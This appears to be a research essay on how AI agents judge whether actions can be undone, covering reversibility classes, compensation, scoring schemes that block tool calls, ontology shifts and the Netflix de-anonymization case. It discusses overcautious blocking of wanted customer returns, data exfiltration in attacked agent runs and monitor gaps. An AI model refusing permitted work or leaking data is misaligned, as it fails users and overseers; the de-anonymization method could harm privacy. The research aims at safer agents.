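*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) treats compensation as a separate operation that needs its own permissions, can itself fail, and need not reverse every external consequence. SagaLLM, an earlier system, used a language model to choose the compensating call and its inputs, but according to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), the model may hallucinate either. If a task passes from one organisation's agent to another's, the second agent may not know how to compensate. *Protecting the System, Stranding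 the User* (2026) therefore proposes attaching the compensating action to the digital token that gives the second agent permission to act. Where no compensation exists, it argues that the system should give the user a decision instead of a rollback.

Few agents can do any of this yet. In the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 of the 435 works examined had any rollback mechanism.

### From restorable to irreversible

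Several schemes from 2026 build on sagas by sorting an agent's actions into three main kinds. A reversible action has an exact inverse, a compensatable one can be offset by a further action, and an irreversible one can be neither reversed nor offset. The most detailed scheme is by Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, who use five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
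|---|---|---|
| R0 | nothing, because the call changes nothing | act |
| R1 | writing back the recorded earlier state | act, then notify the user |
| R2 | a known further action, at a bounded cost, that leads to an acceptable state | ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | a human, an outside process or unbounded effort | ask every time |
| R4 | recovery is impossible | never act autonomously |

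An action belongs in R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent or user concerned already has the authority to restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. If only an administrator can reset a password, changing it fails the authority condition and belongs in R3, so it need not be called either freely reversible or irreversible.

The condition about outsiders puts any deliberate disclosure in R4, even if the sender can delete the message. Moving a meeting in a shared calendar, however, counts as an ordinary reversible change, because the notification sent to everyone invited merely accompanies the change. But if the meeting's title contained the confidential price, the notification would disclose it. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

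Some actions are reversible only for a limited time. A record in the scheme can therefore include an undo window, and anyone who relies on a saved copy must declare how long they will keep it. If a recycle bin keeps files for 30 days, a deletion can be undone only within that time. OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare break-in, so a 30-day window would have closed before the owner knew there was anything to restore.

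Waghmare and Sufi tested some of these claims on real software. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the file they tried. A three-way merge, which uses the saved copy to separate the two edits, removed only the agent's edit. Restoring the copy returns the file to the starting-state baseline, while the merge is meant to produce the inaction baseline. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

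### Beliefs, screens and scores

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates an agent's beliefs from the world. The agent can always roll back its beliefs by deleting part of its context, but it can only partly roll back the world. When a user changes the instructions during a task, the method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. The agent then goes back to just before that action, undoes or compensates for what followed, and makes a new plan.

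An experiment tested this method with the language model DeepSeek-V3 on three simulated jobs, such as planning an event, with 144 runs for each method. An AI judge gave the results an average of 3.07 out of 5, compared with 3.17 when the agent undid everything and started again. The difference was not statistically significant, but the new method discarded only 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again. The tools came with labels, so the experiment measures how useful correct labels are but doesn't test how often labels would be correct.

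After a leak, rolling back beliefs can make things worse, because the assistant may delete its only record that the client has the price.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) applies the three kinds of action to agents that click through ordinary applications. Before a rollback, its system shows the user which effects it can't compensate for. The system met every requirement in 21 of 36 test tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that acted directly and 17 for one that planned first, but it took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent. It succeeded in 4 of 6 tasks that required restoring an earlier state, while the other two agents had no restore function and failed all 8 of theirs.

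In a separate study, 37 people watched replayed runs with the same outcomes in either this system or a chat interface. They felt more able to recover from mistakes with the system, and trusted it more. This may have drawbacks as well as benefits. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* argues that making the reversible parts of a task very easy to undo changes how people and agents treat the irreversible parts.

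A label can also be a number. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a human curator writes an ontology of what each tool does to each kind of record, such as a booking or an order. If another tool exactly undoes an action, the action scores w, the curator's confidence in that entry on a scale from 0 to 1. An action also scores w if it can undo itself under a condition that currently holds. A compensable action scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss covers things like a cancellation fee. Actions that use something up or affect the outside world score 0.

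A sequence of actions gets the score of its weakest step, and the system blocks anything that scores below 0.80. With w = 0.9, a compensable action with a loss of 0.05 scores 0.855 and goes ahead, but one with a loss of 0.2 scores 0.72 and is blocked.

Kang and colleagues tested the scores on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, using six language models and 150 attempted runs for each pairing of model and business. Average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 pairings. Four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models did worse in the shop, where the system often blocked returns and exchanges that may have been what the customers wanted.

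Even the gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a follow-up with one model on the airline tasks, the full ontology raised the reward by 0.080, while a stripped-down version that blocked nearly every change raised it by 0.087. Kang and colleagues conclude that they haven't shown a benefit beyond cautious refusal. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the experiment doesn't establish how much harm the system prevented.

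### One email, several labels

These schemes disagree about sending an email:

| Scheme | How it classifies the email |
|---|---|
| Baheri and Wei, in their simulated file system | harmful only after a deletion elsewhere |
| Waghmare and Sufi | irreversible, if it delivers content to an outsider |
| Zhai and colleagues | compensable, by sending a correction |
| Yang and colleagues | compensatable, if it is a mistaken notification that a cancellation can follow |
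| Kang and colleagues | irreversible, with a score of 0 |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) takes the stricter view and gives a sent email as its example of an effect that nobody can compensate for.

Each label is right for some emails. If the assistant gives the client the wrong time for a meeting, a correction that arrives the day before fixes nearly everything, but if it reveals the firm's lowest price, a correction doesn't help. A reminder sent to the user's own address reaches no outsider, and an email quoting a price already on the firm's website reveals nothing new.

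A program can easily check the recipient. Waghmare and Sufi allow rules based on a call's inputs, so a rule could put messages to the user's own address in a lower class. The content is harder to check. "80 thousand dollars" is the same text whether it is the advertised price or the secret minimum, so a rule would need information about where the figure came from and who already knows it.

The schemes also differ in how they treat asking a human for help. Kang and colleagues score transferring a customer to a human as 0 because it affects someone outside the system, whereas Baheri and Wei treat handing control to a human as the one action that is always safe.

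### What a label leaves out

A label applies to a type of action, but whether a particular action can be undone depends on the state in which the agent takes it. For example, emailing the price to a client who already knows it reveals nothing new. Waghmare and Sufi found similar cases in ordinary software. Their scheme labels a commit in Git, a program that records versions of a project, as restorable. The standard undo worked in ordinary cases, but if the project was in the middle of merging two versions, the undo lost the record of the merge.

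The effects of closing a browser tab varied even more. In the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box. In Safari it didn't, and all three browsers lost text from a more elaborate editor. No single label for "close tab" would be right in all these cases.

A label is a claim about a set of states, like the uniform reversibility that planning researchers define, and it holds only for the states its author had in mind. Predicates handle this better, because a shield can permit a call in one state and forbid it in another. The conditions in Kang and colleagues' ontology partly serve the same purpose. But both approaches again require deciding which facts about the state to record.

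### Who writes the labels?

The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to software, lets tool makers attach hints about whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy data and whether it deals with the outside world. No hint marks an action as compensable, and the standard warns against relying on hints from untrusted sources. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints for 481 tools into their own classes, the results differed from their own labels for 118 tools.

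Waghmare and Sufi's own labels are also drafts. They used AI to help write labels for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150. Sufi rated 148 and agreed with the draft on 75, choosing a higher class for 67 and a lower one for 6. For 139 of the 148, an AI proposed the ratings and Sufi approved them in batches. In one case, the AI classed a browser's search tool as changing nothing, although the tool had an option to write its results to a file. Waghmare and Sufi don't treat the review as independent, but disagreement on about half the tools suggests that the definitions leave a lot to judgement. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

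Their software also passed all 738 checks, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because they derived the expected answers from the same rules the software follows.

In Kang and colleagues' system, a language model can draft entries for the ontology, but they don't take effect until the curator approves them. This protects against invented entries better than against missing ones. If the curator records that cancelling undoes a booking but omits the email that the booking sends to a third party, the system may approve the booking.

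### Harmless calls that combine

Suppose the firm's lowest price is its cost, $70,000, plus a minimum margin of $10,000. The assistant emails the client the cost on Monday, to explain a delay, and the minimum margin on Thursday. A user who approves each email separately may see nothing wrong with either, but the client can add the two numbers to get the firm's lowest price.

Labels on single actions can't capture harm that comes from combining them. Kang and colleagues' rule of scoring a sequence by its weakest step doesn't help, because every step in a harmful sequence may have a high score. No one could label all the combinations either, since 536 tools make 143,380 pairs and about 25.5 million groups of three, before counting different inputs. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge in *Mind the GAP* (2026) that rules checking each call separately miss restricted information that a model pieces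 together from permitted queries.

Predicates can represent a combination of actions that someone has foreseen. In Baheri and Wei's file system, one predicate records that a deletion has happened, after which an otherwise harmless message is unsafe. Waghmare and Sufi use a broader rule of this kind. Once an agent has read any data, every call that could send data out becomes R4 unless its destination is on an approved list.

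The rule was applied to 2,158 recorded runs of the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 of these, an attack had succeeded and the action responsible could be identified. The rule would have paused all 29, while a rule that asks only before writes would have paused 18. In 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the other rule. All 11 extra catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, because a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. But the recordings can't show how users would have responded, and an average of more than one request per run may be enough to make people approve without reading.

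Another approach is to judge the whole sequence of calls, as *SciTrace* (2026) does for agents that carry out scientific research. Its method caught 78.8 per cent of the tasks in which an existing monitor had approved every call but GPT-4o judged the whole sequence unsafe. However, an AI judge's verdict is an uncertain standard.

A system can also hold back irreversible effects until it can check them together. *Janus* (2026) describes Cordon, which places external effects in an outbox and validates the whole task before releasing any of them. If both emails about the price were in the same outbox, a reviewer could see that together they reveal the minimum. But an assistant can't hold back an email if its next step depends on the reply. And if Monday's and Thursday's emails belong to different tasks, they won't be in the same outbox.

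## What happens to a recoverable set when the agent's picture of the world changes?

Labels, predicates and outboxes all rely on distinctions that somebody drew before the agent started work, and people sometimes find out later that they drew the wrong ones. An agent's verdict on what it can undo may change for three reasons, which the confidential email illustrates:

- The world moves to a new state. The client opens the message, so a recall no longer works.
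- The agent learns which state it is in. A read receipt arrives, and the assistant finds out that the client opened the message an hour ago.
- The agent revises what states there are. An assistant whose model covered only mailboxes discovers that people remember what they read.

In the first two cases, the recoverable set stays the same, and either the world has left it or the assistant has a better idea of whether the world is still in it. Only the third case is an ontological shift. This puts the set itself in doubt, because it consists of states the assistant no longer believes in.

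### Carrying a goal into a new model

A goal can lose its meaning in the same way. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) looked for a systematic way to rewrite an agent's goal when the agent replaces its model. Defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings would avoid the problem, because the readings keep their meaning under any model. He rejected this because people care about the environment, and the readings are only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

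His method works for models with a finite number of hidden states. The agent's actions and sensors stay the same, but the states change. He constructs a map φ that gives, for each new state s′, a probability for each old state s. If U₀ is the old utility function, which scores each old state by how good it is, the new one is

U₁(s′) = the sum over old states s of φ(s | s′) × U₀(s).

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map, from old states to new ones, and tests how well each model can simulate the other. He translates a new state into old states, predicts the effect of an action with the old model, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to the new model's prediction. He applies the same test in the opposite direction, and similar tests to the sensor readings. He measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability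 distribution approximates another, and picks the pair of maps with the smallest total divergence.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best map from ten runs of a simple search matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second position with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. The middle position had no exact counterpart, so φ divided it almost equally between the old second and third. The rewritten goal gives a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 to everything else, as most people would expect.

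de Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and he applied it only to goals. It can be extended to recoverable sets by giving each old state a utility of 1 if it is in the set and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the left end of the corridor is the target set T, the backup policy is "walk left", and the agent has two steps in which to get there. In the old model, positions 1, 2 and 3 are recoverable. Carrying this verdict over gives:

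| New position | Old counterpart | Carried-over score | Steps to the left end | Recoverable in the new model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | no |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | no |

The carried-over set includes position 4, from which the agent can't get back in time. The map correctly matches the old position 3 to position 4, the best match available, but recoverability depends on distances, and the corridor turned out to be longer. It is safer to carry over only the failure set F and the target T, which express what the designer wants, and then recompute the recoverable set with the new model's transitions. Here T is still the left end, and recomputing gives positions 1, 2 and 3.

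The fractions in φ can also be misread as chances of getting back. If the agent has only one step, the old recoverable set is positions 1 and 2, and the new position 3 gets a score of 0.503. The score is fractional only because position 3 has no exact counterpart. There is no uncertainty about where the agent is, and it will certainly fail to get back, because the left end is two steps away.

### The Netflix ratings

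Recomputing works in the corridor because the left end still exists in the new model. Targets and failures that involve what people know may not carry over as easily. On 2 October 2006, the film rental company Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 of its subscribers, and offered a million dollars for a better way of recommending films. It replaced the subscribers' names with numbers and said on its website that "all customer identifying information has been removed". It said that even people who knew their own ratings probably couldn't reliably identify their own records, because the data was a small sample and Netflix had altered some of it.

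Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this was wrong. Their method starts with a few facts an outsider might know about a subscriber, such as some films they have seen and roughly when. It scores every record by how well it fits these facts, giving more weight to rarely rated films because fewer people have seen them. It accepts the best match only if it scores well above the second best. With eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates that could be off by two weeks, 99 per cent of the records were unique. For 68 per cent, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough.

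Such facts are easy to find. A colleague might mention them in conversation, and many people post ratings under their own names on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). Narayanan and Shmatikov compared a few dozen IMDb users with the Netflix data and found two very strong matches, 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next-best candidates. They couldn't confirm the matches and offered them only as a proof of concept. One of the matched records contained strong opinions on political and religious films that the user hadn't rated in public. The alterations also gave little protection. They found two acquaintances in the data, and at most 1 of 306 ratings differed for one and 5 of 229 for the other.

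The harm also lasts. If someone links a subscriber called Alice to her record, she can open a new account under another name, but she can never safely discuss the films she rated, because anyone could trace the new name back to her.

Suppose a designer in 2006 had given Netflix's publishing software a model with three states: the ratings are private (P), the ratings are public without names (R), or the names are public too (N). The failure set is N. R is recoverable because the software can stay out of N forever by keeping the names secret, even though it can't get back to P once other people have copies of the ratings.

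A model that allows for linkage has to divide R:

- R₀: the file is online, but nobody has copied it.
- R₁: other people have copies, but nobody has linked a record to a person.
- R₂: somebody has.

R₂ is now a failure as well. In R₀, Netflix can still withdraw the file. In R₁, any stranger with a copy and a few facts can bring about R₂, and Netflix can't prevent it. The release became irreversible as soon as other people had copies, which must have been long before 2008. The research changed people's understanding of the release and probably made attacks easier, but the copies already existed. No calculation with P, R and N could have revealed the danger, because none of those states includes an anonymous record that someone has matched to a person.

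### Three ways for the transfer to fail

A map like de Blanc's would have trouble with this case. Netflix's own servers would probably show the same thing in R₀, R₁ and R₂, so matching sensor readings gives little basis for distinguishing them. If the map sends all three to R, they all get R's label, "recoverable", which is correct only for R₀. The cautious rule for merging states would prevent this error, since under it R is recoverable only if every part of R is, but a designer can apply that rule only after learning what the parts are.

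A distinction in the old model can also disappear from the new one. Netflix's privacy policy separated personal information, such as names and addresses, from non-personal information, such as film ratings. Narayanan and Shmatikov call this a false dichotomy. A rating identifies a subscriber to anyone who knows about it but not to anyone else, so the same fact can be both personal and non-personal. If F contains every state in which personal information is public, the new model has no boundary that matches F's. A state in which ratings are public would correspond partly to R and partly to N, like the middle of the corridor, and the designer would have to decide what a failure score of, say, 0.5 means.

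Finally, the state to return to may have no counterpart in the new model. Suppose T was "the full ratings are public and every subscriber is anonymous". Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that data altered enough to protect the subscribers would no longer be useful for recommending films. If they are right, no state in the new model combines useful public ratings with anonymity. De Blanc's second map would still produce a substitute, because it must assign each old state probabilities over the new states that add up to 1. An unusually large total divergence might be a warning, but it wouldn't show which old state has no counterpart.

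### Does impact survive the change?

Turner's claim that impact isn't primarily about the state of the world rests partly on how people would react to two changes of ontology. In the first, someone forgets what everything is made of and then receives a $20,000 bonus. Turner predicts that the bonus would feel just as important as if they remembered their physics. In the second, someone reads a physics book and concludes that love can't exist because there are only particles. They may lose all sense of what is a big deal, but that sense returns when they realise that valuable things can be made of particles. Turner says he once went through such a crisis. His explanation is that judgements of impact survive a change of ontology unless we can no longer connect the new picture to what we value.

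The Netflix case supports half of this. Subscribers wanted to keep their political views to themselves both before and after 2008, and nobody needed a new theory of value to see that linkage was bad for them. But the verdict on the release changed from harmless to serious. Turner can accept this because his theory concerns what people are able to achieve, and the subscribers learned that they had lost an ability they thought they had. He also requires that an ontology be able to represent what people care about, which P, R and N couldn't do.

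This makes his argument more useful for explaining judgements than for making them in advance. An AUP agent calculates its penalty from its own predictions, so if its model doesn't include linkage, it predicts no loss, however well the designer chose the goals. The argument also assumes that people can recognise what they value in the new picture. They usually can, but software that protects "personal information" as the privacy policy defined it would have kept protecting only names and addresses.

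### When a concept splits

Armstrong calls this kind of breakdown model splintering, where the concepts used to define a goal become ambiguous when the model changes. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he gives the example of an AI that learns from pictures of people. The smiling ones have the word "happy" written on them and the others have "sad". As long as the words and faces agree, the AI has no need to distinguish them. Once it can change the words, it could produce a gloomy face labelled "happy", and its goal then has two possible meanings. Armstrong wants the AI to notice the ambiguity and generate both candidate goals instead of silently continuing with one.

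"Anonymous" splintered in this way. It had meant both "without a name" and "impossible to trace to a person", and for many purposes the two meanings seemed to apply to the same things. After linkage, a target defined by the first meaning still includes the release, but one defined by the second does not. Armstrong points out that some concepts have only one real successor in the new model, as energy more or less did after relativity, while others have several. The old concept of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm people feel.

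*Technical model refinement formalism* describes a model by its features, the environments it covers and a probability distribution. Armstrong compares two models by translating the features of one into those of the other and checking whether the probabilities agree. For example, if all the atoms in a gas are of one kind, a model of bouncing atoms reproduces the simple gas laws and only adds detail to them. If there are several kinds, the model also reveals errors in those laws.

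If the new model only adds detail, the old routes keep their probabilities, and the old recoverable set remains valid as long as the designer still wants to draw F and T in the same places. If the new model reveals errors in the old one, the designer has to recompute the set. Netflix's model had too little detail, but it also contained an error, because its probability of someone finding a subscriber was far too low.

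Splintering doesn't determine which candidate for F or T is right, so a person usually has to choose. The agent may also discover the splintering too late. Armstrong explains that even a picture of a digit has hundreds of features that a classifier could use, and that further examples show which of them actually occur separately. For anonymity, the example that separates the features is a record that has no name but has been traced to a person. An agent that waits for such a record will see one only after a demonstration or an actual breach.

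### Beliefs about the old outcomes

After a shift, the agent also needs new probabilities. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't supply them, because it only redistributes belief among possibilities the agent has already listed, and a possibility that starts with probability zero stays at zero. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, developed a theory for cases where the list grows.

They build each state from acts and consequences. A state specifies which consequence every available act would have, so two acts and two consequences give four states. They distinguish three kinds of discovery:

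- A new consequence adds states. With a third consequence, the four states become nine.
- A new act divides the old states. With a third act, the four states become eight, and each old state corresponds to two new ones.
- A new link between a known act and a known consequence adds nothing to the list of conceivable states, but turns a state that seemed impossible into a possible one.

By this classification, the Netflix case is only partly an ontological shift. Netflix had discussed and dismissed the idea on its website that people could find themselves in the data, so identification was a conceivable consequence. Narayanan and Shmatikov also mention an earlier attack that linked nameless hospital records from Massachusetts to names by using a public list of voters. Netflix's discovery was therefore closer to a link than to a new state. For software that knew only P, R and N, however, R₂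 was a new state, so the same research can be an ontological shift for one agent and an ordinary correction for another.

Karni and Vierø derive from their axioms that, for all three kinds of discovery, the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. Suppose a company thinks that withdrawing a faulty file has a 0.9 probability of solving the problem and a 0.1 probability of failing. It then discovers a third possible outcome, in which someone has already used a copy to identify customers. If it gives this outcome a probability of 0.5, the other two fall to 0.45 and 0.05, which is still a ratio of nine to one.

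The rule preserves comparisons among the old outcomes, but a recoverable set needs more than that. If the company calls an act recoverable when it can repair the damage with a probability of at least 0.8, the act remains recoverable only if the new outcome has a probability of at most 1/9 (about 11 per cent). The theory doesn't determine what that probability should be. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't explain where the first set of probabilities comes from either. That is fair, but the designer still lacks the probability needed to decide whether the act is recoverable.

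The rule is also doubtful when the discovery is evidence about the old outcomes. Learning that strangers can identify customers from a copy might make the company suspect that many copies exist, which would lower the odds that withdrawing the file works below nine to one. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) also relax the theory by allowing a discovery to rule out states that had seemed possible, as happened here with "useful, public and anonymous". If T consisted only of that state, its probability falls to zero, and no rule for adjusting the probabilities of the other states will identify a new state to return to.

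### Concepts that any model must contain

Some concepts may be safe from splintering altogether. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains a given concept, even if the two models look quite different inside. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. They call a latent natural if it meets two conditions for a pair of observations:

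- Mediation: once you know the latent, neither observation gives any further information about the other.
- Redundancy: you can work out the latent from either observation alone.

Their example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Two separate portions of the gas have the same temperature, so measuring either one is enough. Once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about the exact positions of the molecules in one portion from those in the other.

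Suppose both agents make the same predictions about the two observations, and the second agent's latent also satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the first agent's latent is natural, it is a function of the second's. The second agent's latent must carry all the information the two observations share, and this includes the natural latent because each observation alone determines it. They also prove the converse. The second agent could use either observation as its latent, so a concept that can survive every choice of latent must be recoverable from each observation alone.

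The theorem also holds approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats the process. The two results nearly always agree, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that any model that includes the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

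One of their examples covers random processes in which one part of the state almost certainly stays the same for a long time while everything else gets thoroughly mixed. The lasting part is approximately a natural latent between the early state and the late one. An irreversible effect is a change in something that lasts, so the concepts an agent needs to describe what it can't undo may be among those most likely to carry over when its picture of the world changes.

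The conditions are hard to meet, though. Suppose the two observations are the client's offers in May and in June, and the latent is whether the client knows the firm's lowest price. Redundancy requires each month's offers to reveal this. Mediation fails if the client's budget also affects both months' offers, because the May offers then help predict the June offers even after accounting for whether the client knows the price. A natural latent might still exist, but it would be some mixture of knowledge and budget that has no common name.

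Even when both conditions hold, the theorem doesn't cover the routes between states. It only lets a designer who has drawn F or T with a natural latent find the same boundary in the new model. Two models can make the same predictions about what usually happens but different ones about what a backup policy would achieve. The guarantee also requires both models to make the same predictions about the observations it's applied to. Before 2008, Netflix would have predicted that someone's IMDb ratings would be little help in identifying their Netflix record. Narayanan and Shmatikov showed that this was wrong, so the theorem doesn't apply to IMDb ratings and Netflix records, the pair of observations that mattered most.

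### Acting only when several ontologies agree

A designer who can't tell which ontology is right could use several, and let the agent treat an act as recoverable only if it is recoverable under all of them. Deleting a spare copy of a draft would pass whether the model covers mailboxes, people's knowledge or their trust. Sending the confidential price would pass under the mailbox model but fail under the other two, so the assistant would have to ask first. In the interview, Armstrong recommends a similar approach to values, being conservative across the different ways of extending a concept. People disagree about how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth, he says, but hardly any of their answers lead to a world without art or a world without people.

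Each additional ontology makes the test harder to pass. Suppose each one wrongly rejects 5 per cent of harmless acts, independently of the others. About 60 per cent of harmless acts then pass with ten ontologies, and about 8 per cent pass with fifty. A single extreme ontology can also block almost everything. For example, one that treats every full history as a separate state rules out every act except doing nothing.

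Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, raised a sharper version of this objection. The record of Bitcoin transactions keeps growing, so it is always reaching a length that nobody has seen before. Someone who has always wanted a high bank balance might, in theory, want a low one once the record reaches a certain length. Past behaviour fits this preference and a lasting preference for a high balance equally well, but the two conflict beyond that length. Any concept can be extended in such perverse ways, so an agent that had to satisfy every extension could never act.

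Armstrong replied that conservative combination was a placeholder for a method that nobody has worked out yet, and that it fails for values that are strictly opposed. But he would ignore a sudden reversal unless there was evidence for it, since people who wanted their balance to fall after a certain date would probably have said so or made plans. He also suggested adding up the logarithms of the values, which lets a large gain by one standard make up for a modest loss by another. This wouldn't help if recoverability is a yes-or-no verdict, because a 0 from one ontology has a logarithm of minus infinity, which no score from the others can offset. The designer would need graded scores and a reason to trust them.

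Requiring evidence before admitting a candidate ontology is therefore the more promising part of his reply. By October 2006 researchers had already linked the Massachusetts hospital records to names, and in August the internet company AOL had withdrawn a large collection of supposedly anonymous search records. That was enough evidence to admit an ontology in which strangers match records, and Netflix's release would have failed under it. The same rule would probably exclude flips in the length of the Bitcoin record and models that keep every detail of history, since people rarely show signs of caring about either.

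But evidence can only support a possibility that somebody has thought of. Posting holiday photographs might have counted as recoverable under ten different ontologies from the early 2000s, but their agreement would have meant little if all ten left out face recognition. A designer could allow for such gaps by reserving some probability for outcomes that are not on any list. Karni and Vierø (2016) formalise this idea by modelling decision makers who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine and who assign a probability and a value to them. If the reserve is 2 per cent for every act and the agent needs to be 99 per cent sure of recovery, the agent can do nothing. Reserving more for unfamiliar acts than for routine ones avoids this, but someone has to judge which acts are unfamiliar, and in 2006 publishing a table of ratings without names may have looked routine.
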